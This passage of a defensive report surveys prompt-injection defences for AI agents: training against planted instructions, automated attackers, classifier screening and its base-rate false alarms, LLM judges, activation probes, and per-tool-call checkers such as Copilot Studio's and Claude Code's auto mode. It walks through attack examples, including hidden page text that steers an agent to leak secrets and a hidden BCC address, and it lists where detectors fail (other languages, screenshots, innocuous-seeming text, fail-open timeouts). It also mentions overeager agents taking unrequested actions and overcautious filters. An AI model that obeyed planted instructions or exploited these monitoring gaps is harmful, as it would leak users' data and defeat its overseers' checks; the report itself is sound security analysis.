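One reason such training falls short may be that models learn shortcuts. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models often identified the trusted part of a prompt by the kind of task it contained or by how close it was to the beginning. These cues usually match the real boundary in training data, but an attacker can create cases where they don't. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' probe results, in which writing style outweighed the role tags.

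*ASIDE* (Zverev and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the real boundary between instructions and data harder for the model to miss. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. ASIDE rotates those numbers for every token in the data field, so the same word is represented differently as data than as an instruction. This resembles datamarking, but the mark is inside the model, so an attacker who can only write text cannot copy it. The model still has to be trained to respond to the difference correctly.

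### Training against an automated attacker

A fixed set of planted instructions goes out of date. In December 2025 OpenAI described a more continuous process for ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker, rewarding it when an injection worked. The attacking model could submit a draft injection to a simulator, see how the browser agent would reason and act, and revise the draft before its final attempt. This gave it an advantage over outside attackers, who do not normally see the agent's full reasoning.

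When the attacker found a new class of injection that worked, OpenAI used the examples to train a new version of the agent. It also used records of the attacks to improve the monitoring and instructions around the model. One such round produced an agent that OpenAI released to all Atlas users that month. OpenAI's post didn't give attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. As The Decoder noted, OpenAI acknowledged at the time that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

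Google used a similar process for Gemini 2.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes running automated attacks against successive versions of the model and fine-tuning it on the results. Attacks became less successful without a noticeable loss in the model's general ability, but some still worked. More capable models weren't automatically safer, and they may also be better at following an attacker's instructions.

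This approach keeps the training examples up to date as the defence changes. However, the agent learns only from attacks that the developer's own attacker can find, so how well the training carries over to attacks by other people has to be tested.

### Results from 2026

Developers publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) is unusually detailed. Most of its tests compare the model alone with the model plus prompt injection probes, which here means software that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test used auto mode, which combines these probes with a check on tool calls.

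| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Injection safeguards off | Injection safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Same benchmark | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| Coding, older attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 scenarios |
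| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios | No successes |

The scenario counts are the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once. In the computer use test, the agent operates a graphical interface by looking at the screen and clicking.

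These rows describe the same model, but the results range from almost no successful attacks to more than half. Much of the difference comes from the attacks used. The benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions like the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, but nobody wrote them specifically for Fable 5.1. In the coding tests, an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, then ran unchanged against Fable 5.1. The stronger version of the attacker had more training and more varied attacks. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact task and may be noticed after repeated failures.

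Some of the coding results come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has separate classifiers that look for dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology, and these stayed on in every test. When the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger coding test. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so all the successful ones were against Opus 4.8.

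That is encouraging for the new model's training, though the requests were not split randomly between the two models. An attack that looks like hacking is more likely to trigger the classifier, so Fable 5.1 may have received the attacks that were easier to resist. The combined system is what matters for users. The figures imply that attacks succeeded in nearly nine out of ten of the requests the older model received, so a safeguard against hacking was sending requests to a model more vulnerable to these attacks. Anthropic is working on how the classifiers interact.

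The card's results also suggest that newer or larger models are not always safer, and that extra reasoning does not always help. Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, was the hardest to attack in the stronger coding test when no injection safeguards were on. Attacks on it succeeded 19.47% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 40.30% when it did not. Claude Opus 5 was easier to attack when it reasoned, with attacks succeeding 90.93% of the time, compared with 84.94% when it did not.

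A benchmark can change while keeping the same name. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 had a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark in July. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. By then, the published comparison had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the tests included the switch to an older model. Anthropic found that the switch did not reduce robustness on this benchmark, so the new attacks probably account for most of the increase.

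Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts on the September version, the lowest of any model from a developer other than Anthropic. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The test doesn't cleanly compare the models' training, because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include additional safeguards, and tested Claude without its safeguards specific to prompt injection.

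Earlier results show that a model's resistance to attack depends heavily on its environment, so a coding score alone can badly understate the risk of letting the model use a screen. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without outside safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had worked was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

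Anthropic has since released another version, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed that version's system card in November. The September figures are therefore no longer the latest, but the problems of interpreting them remain.

### Lower rates and enforced limits

David C's objection that a language model cannot enforce a difference between instructions and data applies to every method above, including StruQ, which sets only where the boundary lies. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) likewise treats labels, delimiters and the instruction hierarchy as useful for hardening an agent but not as a complete security boundary.

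Most security measures reduce risk without removing it, and the reductions here are large. On the September Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. If a criminal sent the same hidden instruction to 10,000 people whose agents each read it once, training that lowered the success rate from 5% to 1% would mean 400 fewer victims, and it might also make the attack unprofitable.

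Probes help less against an attacker who wants one particular company's data and can keep trying. In the stronger coding test, they reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked fell only from 38 to 36. Anthropic is right that real attackers rarely get 200 tries at a known task, but anyone can subscribe to a widely used agent and practise on their own account, where the victim sees none of the failures.

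The objection and the reply are both correct, but they apply to different attackers. Lower attack success rates protect the public from mass attacks and give monitoring more time to detect a targeted attack. They don't justify giving an agent access that would be disastrous if an attacker could use it.

Safeguards outside the model can also reduce successful attacks more than a better model does. In a browser test that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 lowered the attack success rate from 13.8% to 8.0%. Adding improved safeguards to Opus 4.5 lowered it to 1.4%.

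Some attacks, like the forged invoice, need no planted instruction. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection, a category that also includes harmful software packages an agent uses in its ordinary work. Ignoring instructions in marked content doesn't help against these attacks, because the agent is doing what its user asked.

### When the user wants the document obeyed

Training a model to ignore instructions in documents can also make it fail at legitimate tasks, because many documents are meant to be followed. A programmer may ask a coding agent to install a project using the steps in its setup guide, or a manager may ask a copilot to work through the action items in meeting minutes. A model trained this way may refuse, or summarise the steps instead of carrying them out.

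Wallace and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that any instruction the model encountered while browsing or using tools conflicted with the user's wishes. This assumption made training examples easy to produce, but it is wrong for the setup guide. Datamarking has the same problem if the system prompt forbids the model to follow anything in marked text and the user then asks it to follow instructions there. StruQ and SecAlign train on examples in which the instruction in the data field is always the wrong one to follow, so the model gets no practice at recognising the exceptions.

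OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows a user to explicitly delegate authority to a document. This rule is sensible, but it leaves the model to decide how far the delegation goes. Someone who asks an agent to follow a setup guide presumably wants it to install the listed software. They probably don't want it to upload their passwords, even if that is one of the guide's steps. An employee who knew the purpose of the task would usually see the difference, but the model has to infer it from text that an attacker may have written.

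A developer can measure part of this drawback by including such requests among the legitimate tasks, as AgentDojo does. In one of its office tasks, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague emailed. An agent that ignores every instruction in an email would do very well against the planted attacks but always fail this task.

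## Screening content with classifiers

Marking and training rely on the agent's model to ignore planted instructions. A classifier is a separate model that checks untrusted content before the agent acts on it and labels it malicious or acceptable. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls these detectors the easiest defence to adopt because developers can add one without changing the agent or its model.

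### From text to a score

A classifier can check the user's request, the documents that the orchestrator retrieves, the results that tools return, and the agent's answer. The process is much the same each time:

1. The orchestrator splits the text into segments that fit the classifier's context window.
2. The classifier gives each segment a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the text looks more like an attack.
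3. The software compares each score with a threshold, often 0.5. One segment above the threshold is usually enough to flag the whole document.
4. The orchestrator blocks the request, removes the flagged text, or lets everything through and records an alert.

A check on the agent's answer looks for problems such as private data or signs that the agent followed a planted instruction. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found this check useful for correcting overcautious input filters, which tended to flag technical documentation because it is full of commands. With every defence in place, the system it tested still wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved text.

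### Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard

Prompt Shields, a service that Microsoft runs for its customers, has one detector for attacks by the user and another for instructions hidden in documents. Developers can also apply the document detector to tool results, and can choose whether it blocks an attack or only notes it. Microsoft also recommends checking tool descriptions, where the attack on its example finance agent was hidden.

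Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation from 2024 sets a limit of 10,000 characters per call. According to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, AISIX, a gateway that sends text to the service, splits longer text and checks the pieces one after another, so a long document takes proportionally longer. If the service doesn't respond in time, the gateway blocks the request by default (it fails closed). Microsoft's documentation doesn't give the model's size, speed or accuracy. Customers have to measure speed and accuracy themselves, and repeat the tests occasionally because Microsoft (2025) continually updates the classifier.

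Meta's Prompt Guard is a model that developers can download and run themselves. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* gives these figures for the two current versions:

| | 86M version | 22M version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check 512 tokens on an A100 graphics processor | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |
| English jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| AgentDojo attacks prevented, with utility reduced by 3% | 81.2% | 78.4% |

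The number in each model's name is its size in millions of parameters, the values a model learns in training, but it covers only the main part of the network. Liu lists the complete models at 279 million and 71 million parameters, still far smaller than a model that can run an agent. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* page lists a price of $0.04 per million tokens, so checking 10,000 tool results of 512 tokens each would cost about 20 cents.

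The first Prompt Guard was designed to detect any embedded instruction. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that, on retrieved documents, it caught 90% of attacks but also flagged 69% of harmless text. The classifier did not receive the user's question, and without it an ordinary how-to guide looks much like an injection. Meta dropped the label for embedded instructions because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". Prompt Guard 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. This makes false alarms much rarer, but planted instructions phrased as ordinary requests are largely outside its scope.

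### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 tool results a day and one of them is malicious. The classifier detects 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. On an average day it raises 0.9 real alarms and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,999), so the share of alarms that are real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%.

The classifier correctly classifies 99% of harmless results, but more than 99% of its alarms are false because harmless results are much more common than attacks. Reviewing each alarm for five minutes would take over eight hours a day and find, on average, slightly less than one attack a day.

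Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The second row below is the example just given, and the others are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Attacks detected | False positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | One attack missed every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 5% | 500 | 0.2% | 33 days |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 10 days |
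| High | 70% | 0.1% | 10 | 6.5% | 3 days |
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 1 | 33% | 2 days |

The right row depends on what happens after an alarm. A team that only logs alerts and searches them after an incident can tolerate 500 a day. If the orchestrator blocks whatever the classifier flags, each false alarm may stop a user from finishing a task, so a high threshold makes more sense. *PromptShield* (2025), which describes a research detector unrelated to Microsoft's product, argues for this reason that only performance at low false positive rates matters in practice.

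*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale case similar to the example. The researchers collected web pages that a browser agent had visited over about a year. The agent's own classifier had flagged roughly 603,000 of them, and the researchers added others that matched a list of suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had 1,092,957 pages. Three large models voted on each page and confirmed injections in 58,036, or 5.3%. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, only about one in ten of its flags would have been right.

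Liu measured how false alarms affect an agent's work. The study ran the correct tool calls for two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and the customer service benchmark τ-bench, with no attacker present, so every result was harmless. A popular classifier from Protect AI flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's results, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another classifier, PIGuard, gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 would have stopped only 2.1% of AgentDojo's tasks, and the smaller version would have stopped none.

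A detector with many false alarms on one set of tasks usually had many on the other as well. But its false alarm rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on these tasks. The Protect AI classifier, for example, flagged only 0.5% of web pages. A team can therefore learn a lot with little effort by running a detector on its own agent's normal tool results for a while before letting it block anything. Formatting alone can cause false alarms. When Liu stripped the field names from AgentDojo's results, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%.

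### Classifiers, judges and activation probes

A small classifier usually receives only the text it is checking. The main alternative is to ask a large language model whether the text contains an injection. This model can also be given the user's request and a written explanation of what counts as an attack, but it is slower and far more expensive. In Chen and colleagues' tests, frontier models cost between $18.95 and $180.61 per 1,000 web pages, compared with about $0.18 for a small detector the researchers had trained. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, measured an average of 3.9 seconds per check for a GPT-5.5 judge and 44 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2. Twenty consecutive checks by the GPT-5.5 judge would add more than a minute to a task.

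A judge's accuracy also depends on the wording of its prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested the same Llama model with four prompts. It detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, and its false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. With the most sensitive prompt, the model flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

Stronger models still face a tradeoff between catching attacks and flagging harmless pages. On Chen and colleagues' web pages, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of attacks in the HTML versions but flagged 14% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% of attacks and flagged only 4% of harmless pages. In the example above, a 14% false positive rate would mean 1,400 false alarms a day.

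A language model can help protect another that has the same weaknesses, because the two have different tasks. Chen and colleagues ran 15 models both as judges and as agents on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while working as an agent, the same model flagged that page when its only task was to look for attacks.

A third kind of detector, the probe, reads a language model's internal activity, or activations. Ye and colleagues' probe and TaskTracker, a research system from Microsoft, both work this way. If the probe reads the agent's own model, it adds little computation, because that model has to process the text anyway. The probe also benefits from whatever context the model has, including the user's request.

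Fomin trained simple probes of this kind on 18 datasets and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. With the default threshold, the probes caught 66.7% of indirect injections and flagged 6.8% of harmless text. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% and flagged 0.4%. With a stricter threshold, the probes caught 53.1% and flagged 3.7%, which is still more injections than Prompt Guard 2 caught but about nine times as many false alarms.

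The probes did much worse on unseen datasets. Their AUC, the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless text, was 0.996 in a conventional test, where training and test examples come from the same datasets. On unseen datasets it was 0.912, which means the probes ranked 88 of every 1,000 pairs wrongly, compared with 4 in the conventional test. Fomin found that the probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets themselves. A probe also has to be built separately for each model. On one set of attacks in tool results, probes detected 98.9% with a Llama model and 0% with a small Qwen model.

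A company that rents a closed model can't build a probe for it. Fomin suggests running a smaller open model alongside it and probing that instead, though this probe doesn't show how the agent's own model represents the text.

### Checking the alarms with a better model

A developer can reduce the cost of a judge by giving it only the texts that a cheaper model has flagged. In the base-rate example, the judge would check about 101 results a day rather than 10,000. If it confirmed 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, five false alarms would remain each day, and about 15% of the final alarms would be real. The gain would be smaller if the two models made mistakes on the same texts, which they may well do.

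*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) reports a test of two-stage screening on legal contracts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly cheap model, screened every contract, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked the ones it flagged. Together they caught 90% of the planted instructions with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything. The second check mattered most for contracts containing a harmless note addressed to AI reviewers. Haiku alone flagged 80% of those, while the two models together flagged none.

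Lan and colleagues got a much worse result from a similar idea. They used Prompt Guard 2 first and sent the texts it was unsure about to a GPT-5.5 judge. To keep missed attacks to 1%, they had to send 91.9% of all texts to the judge, and the system still blocked 40.6% of harmless text. Part of the problem was that they had tuned the judge to miss almost nothing. Prompt Guard 2 was also rarely unsure when it was wrong, and the judge could correct only the errors sent to it. The attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed had an average score of 0.011, equivalent to 99% confidence that they were harmless.

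### Is it like spotting a lie?

OpenAI objects to the whole approach, which it calls "AI firewalling". Early injections were blunt commands, but the most effective ones now resemble the persuasion that fraudsters use on people. OpenAI cites an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like routine office correspondence and worked 50% of the time in testing. Catching such a message is as difficult as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. For instance, a fraudulent email giving a supplier's new bank details may have the same wording as a genuine one.

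Supporters of filters usually argue that they are useful even if they miss some attacks. Meta presents Prompt Guard as an extra layer of defense against common attacks and a way to find people who keep trying them. Microsoft feeds Prompt Shields alerts into its Defender security product, where staff can compare them with other signs of an intrusion. Even a weak detector may expose a persistent attacker. If it has a 30% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has an 83% chance of flagging at least one of five attempts, though someone still has to notice that alert among the false ones.

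Independent tests of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model support much of OpenAI's case:

| Test | Material | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | English jailbreaks | 97.5% | 1% |
| Liu | AgentDojo tool results | 69.4% | 1% |
| Liu | τ-bench tool results | 57.9% | 1% |
| Heimann and colleagues | Public legal contracts | 23.9% | 1% |
| Liu | Emails, tables and code from the BIPIA benchmark | 10.4% | 1% |
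| Lan and colleagues | A mixture, mostly BIPIA attacks | 6.8% | 10% (default threshold) |

Meta's figure is for jailbreaks, so the other rows don't contradict it, but it would badly mislead a developer who relied on it when protecting an agent that reads email. All these attacks were also fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt to a detector evade it more often.

Heimann and colleagues tested what small classifiers respond to by writing 504 sentences that varied both what an instruction asked for and how it was phrased. Adding a stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions raised the larger Prompt Guard 2's average score by 0.90. Changing what the sentence asked for made almost no difference, and the classifier flagged harmful requests no more often than harmless ones. Ten of the eleven small classifiers in the study separated harmful from harmless requests poorly or not at all. Five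 simple text-matching rules were competitive with the whole group.

The objection is weaker against a good judge. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the harmful sentences almost 98 percentage points more often than the harmless ones, and raised no false alarms on 1,193 real contracts. But it had a clear description of what to look for, and contracts are a narrow field where instructions to an AI reviewer stand out. A newer model had a 14% false positive rate on ordinary web pages, which suggests that detection is harder outside contracts.

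The reply is right about cost, but it probably overstates the benefit. Chen and colleagues took injections found on live websites and tried them unchanged on seven agents with no filter in place. The injections succeeded in only 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. Current models therefore already ignore most of the common attacks that a filter catches, and the filter's alerts may be more useful than its blocking. Blocking matters more for an older or cheaper model, which is more likely to obey a crude injection.

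### What detectors tend to miss

Training data explains many of the gaps. In Liu's test, PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks and 2.1% of AgentDojo's, both at a 1% false positive rate. PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. A 2026 detector from Horizon Labs, trained on tool results with planted instructions, had the highest scores on both agent benchmarks, 82.2% and 100%, but it caught 31.5% of the attacks in Heimann and colleagues' public contracts. A detector trained on material like the agent's own is a reasonable choice, but its published score may come from a test that resembles its training data more than the agent's work does.

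**Other languages.** According to its 2024 *Prompt Shields* page, Microsoft trained and tested the service on eight languages, and quality may vary in others. Meta's smaller model, which had no multilingual base, does noticeably worse outside English. The language of a page is also not enough to choose a detector, because in 24.4% of Chen and colleagues' examples the injection shared no language with the page around it. Most often, these were English injections on non-English pages.

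**Images.** A text classifier can't check a screenshot, and models that accept images vary widely in how well they detect attacks. GPT-5.4 nano scored 78 out of 100 on F1, which combines attacks caught with false alarms avoided, when it checked web pages as text, but only 38 on screenshots of the same pages. A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on screenshots scored 93, though its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages.

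Surrounding text can make an attack in a long document harder to detect. Protect AI's first classifier flagged three of four conspicuous injections on their own, but when Heimann and colleagues put those three into contracts, it flagged them only 2% of the time. Prompt Guard 2 flagged only two of the four on their own, but it still flagged those two 90% of the time in contracts. Some detectors also cut off text that exceeds their context window, so the developer has to make sure the text is split first.

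Classifiers often miss injected text that looks harmless by itself. In Liu's test on BIPIA, nearly every detector missed at least 80% of the injections that asked for some unrelated but innocent task. Heimann and colleagues included sentences that claimed some authority over the review but gave no instruction, and the small classifiers missed practically all of them. Whether such text is an attack depends on what the user wanted. *AlignSentinel* (2026) therefore trains a detector to distinguish between instructions that fit the agent's task, instructions that don't, and text with no instruction. Even that may not help when each item looks legitimate by itself, as in Microsoft's finance example, where the agent had permission to take every step. A classifier applied to the agent's planned actions has a better chance there, because it examines what the text has led the agent to do.

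## Checking each tool call before it runs

A planted instruction does little harm until the agent acts on it, and most harmful actions need a tool call. Separate software can check that call and block it before the orchestrator runs it.

A checker at this point can flag a tool call without recognising the attack behind it. If the user only asked the agent to find a meeting date, a tool call to email a contract to anyone is suspicious, even if the text that prompted it looked innocent.

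### Copilot Studio's real-time check

Microsoft (2025) described a check of this kind for Copilot Studio agents in September 2025. The checker can be Microsoft's own Defender, another company's product, or software that the customer has written. Microsoft calls the general arrangement external threat detection. It works like this:

1. A user sends the agent a message, or an event such as an incoming email starts it.
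2. The orchestrator plans a tool call, which means choosing a tool and filling in its inputs.
3. Before running the tool, the orchestrator sends the checker the user's latest message, the recent chat history, the outputs of earlier tools, the agent's stated reason for choosing this tool, and the proposed inputs. It also identifies the agent, the user and whatever triggered the task.
4. The checker answers "allow" or "block", and can add a reason.
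5. If the answer is "allow", the tool runs and the user notices nothing. If it is "block", the agent stops work and tells the user that it has blocked their message.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for every tool call in the task. When Defender does the checking, these steps also run before the agent searches its knowledge files. Microsoft's researchers would use this check to stop the attack on their invoice agent.

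In an example from Microsoft's guide for developers building a checker, a user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent asks which customer, and the user answers John Doe. The agent looks up his address, then proposes an email with that address in the "to" field and hacker@evil.com in the BCC field, where other recipients can't see it. The agent's stated reason is only that the user wants to notify the customer.

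The "to" address matches the result of the earlier lookup, but nothing in the conversation accounts for the address in the BCC field. The checker returns "block" and gives the noncompliant BCC address as the reason. The guide doesn't explain how that address got there. It might have come from hidden text in a customer record, an altered tool description or a mistake by the model, but the checker can block the email without knowing which.

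Microsoft's example is an easy one. A real attacker would choose a less obvious address, and some real users routinely copy in a colleague without mentioning them each time. To tell the attacker's address from the colleague's, the checker needs either a list of permitted recipients or good information about how the company works. Microsoft specifies the messages that the two programs exchange but lets whoever builds the checker decide how it judges a call.

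The arrangement also reduces privacy, because the checker receives chat messages and tool outputs that may be confidential. Microsoft warns that an outside provider may process and store this data in another region, under different policies from Microsoft's.

Copilot Studio also limits the checker to agents that use generative orchestration, in which a model chooses the tools. It skips classic agents, which follow conversation flows their makers laid out in advance. A classic agent should be harder to redirect because no model plans its tool calls, but an administrator who turns on the protection can't assume it covers every agent in the company.

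By the end of April 2026, Microsoft (2026) had added a similar check, in preview, to the tooling gateway of Agent 365, its service for managing a company's agents. The gateway can check only calls that pass through it. According to Trent, who writes a newsletter on Microsoft's security products, these are calls to Microsoft's Work IQ tools and to MCP tools that the customer has registered with Agent 365. Calls to any other tools need a separate check.

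Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* explains that Defender still blocks suspicious actions if nobody has connected it to Microsoft 365, but the alerts don't appear in the Defender portal. Users would get messages about blocked requests while the security team saw no sign of an attack.

### When the checker does not answer

The checker has one second to reply. If it takes longer or returns an error, the default setting lets the agent go ahead. An administrator can choose "Block the query" instead. Microsoft documented both options in February 2026, when the feature was still in preview, but a June copy of the developer guide mentions only the default. Administrators should therefore check their own setting.

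Small failure rates add up over a long task. Suppose that 0.5% of checks time out and that a task makes 12 tool calls. If the timeouts are independent, the chance that at least one call goes unchecked is

1 − 0.995¹² ≈ 5.8%.

That is about 58 tasks in every 1,000. If the administrator has chosen to block, those tasks fail instead. Failing open is sensible for an agent that looks up opening hours, but an agent that pays invoices should probably fail closed. A supplier can wait a day for a payment, whereas the company may never recover money sent to a thief.

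Although 5.8% of tasks have at least one check that times out, a much smaller share of attacks would get through as a result. An attack that depends on a single harmful call benefits only if the check on that call times out, which has a 0.5% chance of happening. If the checker misses 10% of the harmful calls it examines, random timeouts raise the share of harmful calls that get through from 10% to 10.45%.

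Outages are a bigger worry than isolated timeouts. If the checker is down for an hour, an agent that fails open runs every tool call unchecked for that hour, and its users may not notice.

The time limit also restricts which checkers a customer can use. The GPT-5.5 judge that Lan and colleagues tested averaged 3.9 seconds. A checker that slow would usually miss the deadline, and under the default setting most of its verdicts would arrive after the tool had run. A customer who wants a careful judge therefore has to find a fast one, or use it only for the few calls that a quicker check can't settle.

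### Hooks for agents on employees' computers

Coding assistants and similar agents often run on an employee's own computer, outside Copilot Studio, so Microsoft can't rely on its own orchestrator to call the checker. Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security product for computers, uses hooks instead. The agent's maker builds these into the loop, and the agent's software pauses at each one while Defender scans what is passing through. Microsoft uses three:

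| Hook | What Defender scans | What a block can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | The request that the user has submitted | The agent starting work on it |
| Before a tool call | The tool and its proposed inputs | The action |
| After a tool result | The text that came back | The agent acting on that text |

In Microsoft's example, a coding agent fetches a project's documentation to answer a question. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to read a local file of secrets and post the contents to an outside address. Defender finds the injection in the tool result and stops the agent before any data leaves the computer.

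In this example, Defender does the same job as the content classifiers described earlier, and the outcome depends on whether it recognises the hidden text. If it doesn't, the hook before the next tool call gives it another chance to stop the attack when the agent tries to post the file. The hook that runs after a tool returns its result can keep a web page from misleading the agent, but it can't undo something the tool has already done, such as sending an email.

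Hooks work only with agents that offer them. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) announced Microsoft's preview in June 2026. The preview covered Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, with OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex to follow. By late October, Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) described a second method, network inspection, for some agents without hooks.

Agent discovery became generally available that month and by then covered more than 50 agents and MCP servers on Windows and macOS. Runtime protection was still in preview and only on Windows, and its coverage varied by agent. An agent can therefore appear in a company's inventory while nothing checks its tool calls.

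On 17 November, Microsoft announced in *Ignite 2026* (2026) that it was further extending runtime protection for local agents on Windows. In a companion post (Microsoft, 2026), it promised controls that let a security team restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee who uses it.

Nair (2026) notes in *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune* that the protection is off by default and needs Defender's antivirus running with real-time protection on. An administrator can also set the protection to report injections without blocking them, so a company can have it turned on and still not block any.

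### Asking whether the action fits the request

Besides scanning a tool call for injections, a checker can compare the proposed action with what the user asked for and block it if it doesn't fit. This comparison covers a wider range of problems, since an agent may delete the wrong files with no attacker involved.

AlignmentCheck, part of the LlamaFirewall toolkit that Meta released in 2025, uses a large language model to read the agent's reasoning and actions during the task and judge whether they still serve the user's goal. If an agent asked to summarise reviews starts to reason about finding passwords, AlignmentCheck may catch the change before the agent requests anything harmful.

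The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does a similar job with less input. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic removes everything except the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations or any tool results.

Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a classifier check. The agent can also edit files in its current project without one, because the user can review those edits later. The classifier checks most other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages, using outside services, and changing files elsewhere on the computer. A separate probe scans tool results for injections and adds a warning for the agent if it finds one.

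The classifier works in two stages. First, a model (originally Claude Sonnet 4.6) gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs immediately. Otherwise, the same model reasons through the case before making a final decision.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless the user has approved it, and not to treat a question such as "can we fix this?" as an order. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared computer cluster. Auto mode should block that, because the job might belong to someone else.

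A block in auto mode also disrupts the user less than one in Copilot Studio. The agent receives the refusal and the reason for it, then looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

Even a low false positive rate affects many long sessions. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% per action, which means a 33% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent actions. If each false alarm ended the session, people would soon turn auto mode off.

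But a hijacked agent also gets another try. If the classifier misses 5.7% of attempts to send data out, and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three attempts has a 16% chance of getting at least one through. The real figure may be lower, since the classifier also receives the earlier calls and repeated, similar attempts ought to look suspicious.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default. Sessions that a script starts without a user present still begin in manual mode, as do those set up for US health privacy rules.

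### How often the checkers are wrong

Microsoft's documentation describes attacks that Defender would block, but neither it nor the January post about the invoice agent gives a miss rate or false positive rate for Defender's checks on tool calls. Both explain how the checks work, but customers have to measure the checks' accuracy on their own agents. The published figures below are for auto mode.

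| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary use by its staff (10,000 actions) | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real cases of an overeager agent (52) | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, invented attempts to send data out (1,000) | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands (1,053) | 11% | Not reported |
| Apollo Research, synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
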